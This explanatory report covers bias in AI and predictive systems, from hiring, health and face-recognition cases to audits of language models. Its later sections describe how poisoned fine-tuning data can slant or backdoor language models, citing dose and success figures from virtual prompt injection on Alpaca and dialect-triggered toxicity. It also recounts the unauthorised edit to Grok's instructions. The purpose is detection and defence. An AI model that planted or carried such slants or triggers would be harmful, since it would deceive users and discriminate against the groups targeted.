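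By 2015 Amazon had realised that its recruiting software was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but had no guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random.

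Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Nobody has shown that any particular woman lost a job because of the tool.

Dastin does not report what the models were trained to predict, so it isn't certain that they copied biased hiring decisions. If they favored résumés like the ones Amazon usually received, the shortage of women among past applicants could have produced the same result. The cause would matter to a company with a similar fault, because collecting more résumés from women would help with a shortage but would not correct unfair decisions in the records.

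### A proxy for the thing wanted

When nobody has recorded the quantity a company wants to predict, the developer may use a proxy. US health systems use software to find patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the scores, insurance claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

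The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

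The software's bias came from its target, which was the patient's medical costs in the following year. Race was not an input. The software predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, transport, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients. Because the software predicted costs accurately, it was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were, and a test of its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

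Doctors at the hospital made most of the final enrolment decisions, but this human check corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled people at the same rate for each score without regard to race.

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, all without race, and changed only what each one predicted. When a model predicted total costs, 14.1% of its highest-risk patients were Black. When it predicted chronic illnesses, the figure was 26.7%. The illness model was worse at identifying high-cost patients. Those it picked accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

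After finishing the analysis, the team contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. In the manufacturer's data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. In a trial, a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The two sides were still working towards a revised product when the paper appeared. The trial suggests looking first at what a model predicts, since the developers needed to change only that and could leave the rest of the method alone.

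### Groups missing from the data

A model learns little about people who rarely appear in its training data. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that labelled faces as male or female. Light-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of the two existing test sets they examined, so a product could score well on these sets while failing on darker faces.

They assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist determined each member's skin type. They ran the test in April and May 2017. The final column of the table shows the results of a repeat test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions.

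| Product | Error on all faces, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap between best and worst group, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% | 16.7 points |

The companies did not disclose their training data, so the absence of some groups from it is the likely but unproven explanation. Poor photographs might also have caused the errors, since those from the African parliaments were generally worse. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were good and the members' skin tones varied widely, and found the same pattern. They suggest that the training data may have contained too few of the facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that go with darker skin.

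The repeat test added Amazon and Kairos to the companies audited in 2017. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%, similar to those of the original three before they released new versions. Public criticism seems to have had more effect than general awareness of the problem.

Bias has lasted longer in matching faces to people than in guessing gender. UK police use a tool that compares a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photographs. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that when the National Physical Laboratory tested the tool at a lower accuracy setting, false match rates were 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. At those rates, a search for someone who is not in the database returns a wrong match about once in 2,500 searches for white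 people and about once in ten for Black women.

Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes documents showing that officials had known about the bias for more than a year. Police forces had successfully argued for the biased system because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The UK's data regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm with, in its words, "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Nobody had set out to make the first tool biased, but "unintended" no longer describes a bias well once the people in charge know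 about it and keep the system running.

A wrong face recognition match can seriously harm the person it identifies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a Tennessee grandmother whom police jailed for nearly six months over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She lost her home. She was white, but most people known to have been harmed by such errors are not.

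### Decisions that shape later data

A model's decisions can affect the records that its developers use to train the next version. Obermeyer and colleagues, citing a 2016 paper by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, give crime-prediction software as an example. Police can record only the crimes they know about, and they know more about the places they watch most closely.

Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year that only a patrol would notice, and each patrol records ten of them. Police send six patrols to the north and four to the south, so they record 60 offences in the north and 40 in the south. A model trained on those figures predicts more crime in the north. If the force sends six patrols there again, it gets the same figures and the prediction appears to have come true, although both districts have the same number of offences. If the force instead responds to the prediction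 by sending eight patrols north and two south, the next year's records will show 80 offences in the north and 20 in the south, and the bias will have grown.

This arithmetic shows how such a loop can work, but it doesn't measure how strong the loop is in any real city. Residents also report crimes, and those reports depend less on patrols.

A lender has a similar problem, because it finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its model turns down nearly everyone from one neighbourhood, the lender will have almost no evidence of whether they would have repaid, however often it retrains the model. It would have to approve some of them to find out, because the model's accuracy on the loans it did make does not measure how the rejected applicants would have done.

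### Comparing selection rates

The simplest check for any of these faults is to compare how often the system chooses people from each group. The selection-rate ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one. If a recruiting system shortlists 60 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men, the rates are 30% and 50%, and the ratio is 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, set out in US employment guidelines in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

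The ratio is only a first check. If a system shortlists 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the ratio is still 0.6, but the difference could easily be chance, because two more women on the shortlist would close the gap. The ratio can also look harmless when the system makes a rare but serious decision. If a fraud system blocks 2% of one group's payments and 1% of another's, it lets through 98% and 99%, so the ratio is 0.99 even though the first group's payments are twice as likely to be blocked.

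The ratio also doesn't explain the difference. If a larger share of the men than of the women in a pool have the licence that a job requires, an employer that shortlists only licensed people will have a low ratio even if it treats all licensed applicants the same. To judge whether the system is making worse mistakes about one group, a company has to compare the system's decisions with the truth, which it can do in several ways.

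### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose a lender uses a model to assess 1,000 people from each of two groups. In group A, 50% are qualified for a loan, and in group B, 20% are. For both groups, the model has a precision of 80%, meaning that 80% of the people it accepts are qualified, and a hit rate of 80%, meaning that it accepts 80% of the people who are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
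| Qualified people | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified people accepted | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Hit rate | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Share of unqualified people accepted | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The model looks fair to the lender because approved customers are equally good in both groups, and to qualified applicants because they have the same chance of a loan in either group. But an unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to get a loan as one in group B. The selection-rate ratio (group B's approval rate divided by group A's) is 0.4, far below the warning level.

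Better programming can't remove the conflict while the model makes mistakes, because the measures are tied together. If p is the share of a group that qualifies, then:

share of unqualified people accepted = hit rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × p ÷ (1 − p)

The share of unqualified people accepted is 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 20% for group A and 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 5% for group B. When both groups have the same precision and hit rate, any difference between these figures comes from p, the share of people who are qualified. The figures can therefore be equal only if p is the same in both groups, or if the model never accepts an unqualified person, which makes both figures zero. If the lender cut group A's figure to 5% without turning away any more qualified people, precision in group A would rise to 400 out of 425, or 94%, and would no longer match group B's.

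Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a closely related result for risk scores in 2016. They showed that, except in special cases, a score can't both indicate the same probability of an outcome in every group and have the same average in each group among people with the same outcome.

Someone therefore has to decide which errors matter most. Getting a loan may harm an unqualified borrower, but a false police match always harms an innocent person, so the natural figure to compare for face searches is the share of wrong matches in each group. In the hospital study, Obermeyer and colleagues found that the scores meant nearly the same thing for Black and White patients when judged by later costs, but not when judged by illness. They chose illness as the measure because the programme existed to help sick people.

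The conflict also depends on the difference between the groups being real. If the lender's records show that 20% of group B qualifies because past staff wrongly marked other members as bad risks, the true share may be higher, and the old bias will look like an unavoidable trade-off.

### Audits of language models in hiring

Employers now also use general-purpose language models to sort applications, usually without training them on the employer's past decisions. These models may still have learned associations with race or gender from web text, which post-training can weaken, leave unchanged or reverse. Researchers test for them with a method from labour economics, submitting applications that are identical except for a name that suggests the applicant's race or gender and comparing the responses. In a 2004 study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan that used real job advertisements,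 applications with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models fictitious applications for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the US and asked for a "yes" or "no" on a phone screening. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, recommended applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. The researchers compare this with a gap of 1.6 points in a large field experiment with human recruiters.

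None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by between 0.61 and 3.01 points, and two others leaned that way, but not significantly after a correction for testing many models. The remaining four had no detectable gap. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve models tested favoured women, with Claude 3 Haiku showing the largest gap at 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or gender.

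Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and has since brought some of them back. This is a hypothesis, because they did not examine how any of the models were trained, and their before-and-after comparison has only one model in the "before" group. But the results show that a company can't assume which way a model is biased, or that a new version has the same bias as the old one.

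Gaps this small can pass the four-fifths test. If a model accepted 50% of one group and 47% of the other, the ratio would be 0.94. The 2004 field experiment found a gap of about the same number of points, but employers called back so few people that the ratio was about 0.67. Small gaps still add up when one model screens applications for many employers. Across 500,000 applications from Black candidates, a gap of 2.12 points would mean about 10,600 fewer callbacks.

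*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found even less bias. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about hiring, consumer lending and emergency patient triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four cases. None of the 36 comparisons between groups planned in advance was statistically significant after correction. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, on a base of 56%.

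To check whether their test could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to some of the triage rankings. Their method recovered 0.48 rank positions of an added difference of 0.50, but it was unreliable for differences of 0.10 or less. For hiring, they could rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported, but the lending and triage rankings were not precise enough for this. They used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, and they caution against treating the result as a certificate of fairness.

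For anyone buying an audit, their most useful finding is that equal rankings for otherwise identical applications may not show that a model is unbiased. When the four applications in a ranking differed only in names suggesting different races, the models always ranked them equally. They did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so those ties don't show whether race affects the rankings. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers got usable rankings only by hiding the comparison among applications of different quality. In those rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, at least as much as any effect of race or gender.

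### Audits in lending and medicine

The evidence of bias in lending varies with the model's task. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), researchers asked models to act as loan officers and varied only the stated race of the mortgage applicant. With a short prompt, the recommendations differed by race in 51% of cases. A more detailed prompt generally reduced the number and size of the differences. The 51% includes any difference in the interest rate, however small and whichever group it favoured, so it measures inconsistency better than disadvantage.

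*MortarBench* (2026) examined an earlier step, in which AI agents read an applicant's bank statements. The researchers inserted an incoming payment, changed only the sender's name, and checked whether the agent classified the payment as foreign. On average, the rate of foreign classification was 58.3 percentage points higher for non-English names than for English ones. The researchers' own agent reduced the gap to 33.1 points. Models from Chinese companies were just as likely as other models to treat Chinese names as foreign.

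A name is poor evidence of where a payment came from, and a wrong classification could lead to extra questions or delay for the applicant. An audit of final approvals might miss this. For example, Vohra and Ravikiran gave their models finished credit files, so their test did not cover any bias in preparing such files.

In medicine, some of the largest reported differences involve models recommending more treatment for certain groups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but a different description of the patient. Across more than 1.7 million outputs, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. According to the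 summary, LGBTQIA+ patients received mental health recommendations at roughly six to seven times the rate for other groups. The models were also more likely to recommend advanced imaging for high-income patients.

Unnecessary care can harm patients. An invasive procedure carries risks, and a psychiatric assessment may delay treatment for the actual complaint. The differences in the models' output had no clinical justification, because the medical facts were identical.

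Other medical audits report several kinds of bias. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, more often suggested transferring uninsured patients and rated women as needing less pain medication. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that bias is common, though its evidence includes old models such as GPT-3.5-turbo, which predicted death for 56.5% of White patients and up to 62.3% of Black patients.

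Part of the disagreement between audits probably comes from how they tell the model which group a person belongs to. Omar and colleagues stated it outright, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran only implied it with a name, which a model may not notice and which can also suggest social class. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues to a person's group. Cues for the same group changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. A supplier that tested with names alone has not shown how its model will respond when an applicant's letter mentions a mosque, a wheelchair or a pregnancy.

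## Can bias be planted on purpose, and how would anyone tell?

Researchers have deliberately made models unfair by poisoning their training data, often with little effect on overall accuracy. The result can look just like accidental bias, so a company that finds a biased model has to investigate the cause.

### Attacks on fairness

The early experiments used small predictive models. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, trained models on the records of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be rearrested within two years. They added poisoned records designed to widen the gap between a privileged and an unprivileged group. The poisoned models made more errors in favour of the privileged group and against the unprivileged one, while accuracy fell only modestly. An ordinary poisoning attack, aimed at accuracy, had much less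 effect on fairness.

An attacker can bias a model with little loss of accuracy by changing mostly borderline decisions, where the model is close to guessing anyway. Suppose a lender's model approves 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women. After an attack, it approves 25 more men, 12 of them qualified, and rejects 40 more women, 21 of them qualified. The attack adds 34 mistakes but corrects 31 others, so accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. The selection-rate ratio falls from 1 to 0.76, below the four-fifths warning level.

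The attack also worked when Solans and colleagues had no access to the target model or its training data and designed the poison using a stand-in model trained on similar records. In that version, the effects became erratic once the poison exceeded about 20%, and accuracy sometimes dropped enough to reveal the attack.

In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) widened the gap in how models treated men and women on three datasets, covering credit, rearrest and drug use. One method places wrongly labelled records close to real records of people of the same gender, so that the model learns the wrong answer for similar people. The researchers suggest that an attacker might want to profit from biased loan decisions, or to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair.

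These attacks used a lot of poisoned data. Mehrabi and colleagues tested amounts such as one poisoned record for every ten clean ones, and up to one for every clean record. The attacks probably used so much because a lender's files contain many clean records about men and women, which the attacker has to outweigh, as the spam sender did with the word "prize". An insider at a company with a small dataset could do this, but it would be much harder for a stranger posting on the web. Building a model to satisfy a fairness measure does not guarantee protection either, since *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) extends the method to such models.

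### Slanting a chatbot on one subject

An attacker needs far less to slant a language model on a single subject. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on Alpaca, an early open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. The researchers replaced a few of the 52,000 examples used to fine-tune it with ordinary questions about Joe Biden and negatively slanted answers. They call this form of data poisoning virtual prompt injection because the resulting model behaved as if the user had added "Describe Joe Biden negatively" to the question.

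With 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data, the share of negative answers to questions about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. With only 26 examples, it reached 26%. With 520 it was 44.5%, and adding more made little difference, probably because some questions ask for plain facts or for Biden's achievements. The same number of examples raised the share of negative answers about OpenAI from 6% to 72%, but about abortion only from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suspect that a model is harder to bias on subjects that its pretraining data covers at length.

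General tests would not have caught this. The model's average score on unrelated requests was 5.0 out of 10, compared with 5.1 before the attack, and its views on comparable subjects barely changed. Its answers about Biden did get worse, from 7.3 to 5.3, but a tester would have to suspect that subject to look there. (Other AI models gave all these ratings, so the exact figures depend on their judgement.)

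The poisoned examples also contained no unusual word that a filter could detect. When Graf and colleagues used software to rephrase poisoned web text, slanted claims written in ordinary prose survived in 65.3% of documents, while the trigger string from another attack survived in 6.7%. Yan and colleagues had more success with a filter that scored each example's quality, because answers with an unrequested slant tend to score badly. The filter removed most of the poison in most tests but worked less well when the topic was abortion.

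Asking the poisoned Alpaca model to avoid bias had almost no effect. The same request cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still well above the 0.5% from a clean model.

All these models are old. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) reports that five kinds of backdoor still worked in an average of 74.6% of attempts on four newer open-weight models with no defence. Those backdoors made the models give harmful answers, but did not slant their opinions.

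### Poison tied to a dialect

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, tested whether an attacker could use a dialect as the trigger. They fine-tuned four small open-weight models on ordinary examples plus 4 to 200 poisoned ones, which paired a prompt in African American Vernacular English with a toxic, stereotyped reply. They then gave the models the same prompts in that dialect and in Standard American English, and scored the replies for toxicity with a program called Detoxify. The table gives the scores for the two Llama models, with the dialect first and standard English second.

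| Clean examples (approximate) | Poisoned examples | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.60 / 0.30 | 5.30 / 0.80 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 1.01 / 0.04 | 1.75 / 1.66 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 7.99 / 1.79 | 3.42 / 1.21 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 23.84 / 11.5 | 35.07 / 4.47 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 16.58 / 0.35 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 4.36 / 0.56 | 1.45 / 0.49 |
| 15,000 | 200 | 66.1 / 7.40 | 2.43 / 1.82 |

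Abbas and colleagues found that with 200 poisoned examples among 4,000, both models became much more toxic, especially in reply to the dialect. They conclude that even small amounts of poison increase toxicity towards people who write in the dialect, and that larger models are more susceptible. Their table supports a weaker claim, because the larger model's scores rise and fall with no clear relation to the dose. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000, it was less toxic towards the dialect than the clean model, which already had a marked gap. The researchers give no margins of error, so some of these differences may be chance.

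They also asked GPT-4o to look for racial stereotypes in the replies. It found them in 72% of the larger Llama model's answers after training with the highest ratio of poisoned to clean data. For the other two models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, it found them in 32% to 50% of answers at every ratio, with no clear rise as the ratio increased. The researchers gave no figure for the clean models. The poisoned models also complied with requests for racist content that the clean ones had refused. The researchers didn't test general ability, so the study doesn't establish that a poisoned model would pass ordinary checks. But a company that tests its chatbot only in standard English could miss a result like that of the larger Llama model with 50 poisoned examples, which scored 16.58 for the dialect but only 0.35 for standard English.

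### The edit to Grok's instructions

An insider can slant a chatbot without touching its training data. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about baseball or video games. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said an employee had made an unauthorised change on 14 May that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The employee had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's question.

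Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports xAI's statement that the change had bypassed its review process. The company reversed the edit, published Grok's instructions and promised extra checks, but did not say who was responsible. VentureBeat called xAI's explanation far from precise on the technical details, but the explanation fits what users saw. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, noticed that Grok made nearly identical points whatever people asked, and inferred that somebody had hard-coded the response.

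Somebody had chosen the message and the training data had not changed, so this was neither accidental bias nor data poisoning. It was also much easier to undo, and the posts appeared to have stopped within about a day. xAI had already blamed an employee for a similar edit in February that told Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. In July it removed another instruction after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

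A company with a slanted chatbot should therefore check the instructions and the retrieval store before the training data. Restoring earlier versions is quick and will usually show whether either one is the cause. If neither is, or if the model is a predictive one with no instructions, the investigator has to examine the training data.

### Does the skew depend on an unusual word or context?

Suppose the lender notices that its model approves 55% of men and 42% of women, but doesn't know why. It can test the model on pairs of applications that differ in only one detail. If the model rejects women only when the application mentions a certain employer, somebody may have planted a trigger.

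Yet a model can react to a particular word even if no attacker planted the reaction. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the US security company CrowdStrike, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. According to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, about 19% of the code was vulnerable in neutral conditions, compared with 27.2% when the prompt placed the work in Tibet. SecurityBrief UK describes a possible explanation called "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave one way has unexpected effects elsewhere. In this case, political training may have accidentally made the code less secure.

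The investigator must also allow for chance. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that CrowdStrike ran 30,250 tests with 121 settings of trigger words. If none of those words had an effect, about six settings would still look significant at the usual 5% level. A suspicious word therefore needs a second test on new prompts.

A negative result proves little, because investigators can test only the trigger words they think of, and the fairness attacks on predictive models used no trigger.

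### Did it begin with one version of the data?

If the lender has kept its old models, it can run the same test applications through each of them. If a gap first appears in the April version, the lender can look into what changed since March.

A bias that begins suddenly might come from an attack, or from a new branch, a new labelling contractor or a different base model. Accidental causes are probably far more common, which makes a sudden start weaker evidence of poisoning. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 biased models were poisoned, and that the bias began suddenly in 8 of those 10 and in 99 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 107 sudden cases, or about 7%, would then be poisoning. A gradual start doesn't rule out an attack, because someone who poisons user feedback can do it slowly.

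### Do the responsible examples share a source?

Data attribution methods estimate which training examples contributed most to a particular output. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) puts the cost of ranking all 378,341 examples in one post-training dataset, for an open model with 7 billion parameters, at between $30 and $500, depending on the method. Pretraining data is far larger, though, and a company that bought its model usually can't access it.

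If one contractor labelled 60 of the 100 most influential records, the lender needs to know what share of all the records that contractor labelled. The result is alarming if the share is 5%, but unremarkable if it is 55%. Even a disproportionate number could come from badly written instructions to the contractor's workers rather than deliberate bias. Finding no common source doesn't rule out an attack, since an attacker may use many accounts or bias the data by choosing which genuine records to include.

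The rankings are uncertain. Nobody knows the correct ranking for a real dataset, so researchers usually test these methods by planting bad examples and checking whether the methods find them, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) does. A method that finds planted harmful text may be worse at finding subtly unfair loan decisions. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that one method alone may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. In a dispute, a supplier and its customer could each use a different ranking to blame the other. They would do better to agree on the methods before either sees the results.

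### Does it vanish when the company removes that source and retrains?

The best evidence that the contractor's records caused the gap comes from retraining the model without them. If the gap closes, those records were probably producing it. The lender should also retrain several times, each time leaving out a random set of records of the same size, because retraining alone can change the gap.

Few buyers can run this test on a supplier's language model, because it requires the original data, the training software and copies of the model saved during training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes the OLMo family as the only recent, competitive open models whose developers release all of these. The lender's own predictive model is much easier to retrain.

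The test can mislead in both directions. The gap may remain because the lender started from a copy of the model that had already learned from the bad records, or because another source contains the same bias. The gap may also close when the records were unfair but not planted, since removing a prejudiced manager's decisions would have the same effect as removing a saboteur's.

### Does it match a known pattern in the historical records?

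If the lender's staff approved men and women at similarly unequal rates for years before the lender had a model, the model probably learned the gap from their decisions. A new gap is more suspicious, although a badly chosen proxy or too little data about women could also cause one.

A model whose bias matches past decisions may still have been tampered with, because an attacker can worsen a bias that already exists. In tests on artificial data, Solans and colleagues found that their attack damaged fairness more when the two groups were already far apart. The lender should compare the size of the gap as well as its direction. If staff approved 50% of women and 55% of men but the model approves 42% and 55%, past decisions explain only 5 points of the model's 13-point gap.

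Solans and colleagues also point out that a small number of accidental labelling errors could do the same damage as deliberate ones, so the lender can't tell from the data alone whether anyone meant to cause the bias. It needs evidence of who changed the records, when, and on whose instructions. It could also ask the contractor's workers to label some of the disputed records again without telling them why. Workers who misunderstood the instructions will probably repeat their mistakes, while a saboteur who suspects a check may label the records correctly.

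## Can a poisoned model be detected or repaired?

Defenders can filter out crudely poisoned data, and recent scanners find many simple backdoors in open-weight models. But no published method finds every backdoor, and a company that repairs a model can seldom prove that the hidden behaviour is gone. A company's options depend largely on whether it has the training data, the model's parameters, or neither.

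### Filtering the training data

The simplest filters check each piece of text by itself, and they miss most disguised triggers. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested off-the-shelf text scanners on prompts containing triggers. Two scanners that look for prompt injection flagged almost none. A gibberish detector did best, flagging 70% of the prompts in which the trigger was a look-alike character from another alphabet, but only 4% to 6% of those in which it was an inserted word.

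Outlier detection compares training examples with one another to find poisoned ones. A model that has learned a backdoor must represent the trigger somewhere in its features, so poisoned examples tend to share a pattern in those features that clean examples with the same label lack. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, calculates each example's features, removes the outliers and trains again on the rest.

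Two well-known methods from 2018 look for poisoned examples in the training data. Activation clustering, by Bryant Chen and colleagues, sorts all the examples with one label into two groups with similar features. If one group is much smaller than the other, it may be the poison. Spectral signatures, by Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry, finds the direction in which the features of those examples vary most, then removes the examples furthest from the average along it.

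Suppose a bank has 1,000 payments labelled genuine, and 50 of them contain a planted pattern. Along the direction that represents the pattern, clean payments score about 0 and poisoned ones about 10, so the pattern adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance, a measure of spread. If the difference between business and personal payments produces a variance of 3 in another direction, the method picks the pattern's direction because its variance is larger, and removes the right records. With only 5 poisoned payments, the pattern adds about 0.5, so the method picks the other direction and deletes legitimate business payments.

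Outlier detection is weakest against small amounts of poison, which can be enough to create a backdoor. It can also introduce bias by removing records of people who rarely appear in the data. Subliminal learning is even harder to filter out, because the training examples contain no visible trace of the trait they pass on.

### Rewriting the training data

A developer can also rewrite every example instead of deciding which ones to delete. Halloran and Bhatt gave each fine-tuning example to a language model, together with similar examples from a trusted collection, and had it write a safe version. They tested this against the five backdoors mentioned earlier, on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares their method with some alternatives on average attack success rate and on the total time to prepare the data, train one of the models and test it against one attack.

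| Defence | Attack success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW, which changes the training method | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen, which filters suspicious words as the model writes | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Rewriting with trusted examples took 38.5% longer than using no defence. Halloran and Bhatt report no loss of performance on ordinary language tasks. CleanGen did slightly better on one of the four models, but the model took almost 100 times as long to answer the test prompts. A company would face that delay for as long as it used the model.

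With rewriting, the backdoors still worked in almost a third of attempts, and in 44.6% on one model. Halloran and Bhatt also prove mathematically that adding trusted examples makes a safe rewrite more likely, but their proof doesn't give the probability.

Their rewriting model had instructions to remove harmful content. It may do worse with a hidden product preference or an unfair loan decision, because these don't look harmful. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rephrasing removed far fewer slanted claims than it did trigger strings. A company also has to trust the rewriting model, and the one in these experiments was a modified open-weight model.

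### Training many models and taking a vote

Filtering and rewriting offer no guarantee, because a new kind of poison may get past them. In 2021, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published a method that does offer one. The developer assigns each training record to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on that record, so adding one record doesn't move any others. The developer then trains a separate model on each part. The models vote on how to classify each new case, and the answer with the most votes wins.

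A poisoned record that an attacker adds goes into one part, so it can corrupt only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the right answer to the attacker's, which cuts the lead by two. Suppose 70 of 100 models call a payment fraudulent and 30 call it genuine, a lead of 40. After 19 poisoned records, the vote is still at least 51 to 49, but a twentieth could produce a tie. In general:

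poisoned records a decision survives = (lead − 1) ÷ 2, rounded down

The guarantee holds whatever the records contain, so correct labels and clever triggers don't help the attacker. It is weaker if the attacker alters existing records, because a changed record may move from one part of the data to another and corrupt two models. The same lead of 40 would then be safe against only 9 changes. The guarantee applies to each decision separately. If the models split 52 to 48 on a payment, the decision is guaranteed against only one added record.

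Training many models on separate parts of the data and having them vote is impractical for large language models. To survive the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor, a decision would need a lead of 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models that all agree. Dividing the 260 billion tokens in the largest of those experiments among 501 models would leave each with about 519 million, far too few to train a good model of that size. The developer would also have to run every model for each answer, and open-ended answers are hard to put to a vote because two good replies rarely use the same words.

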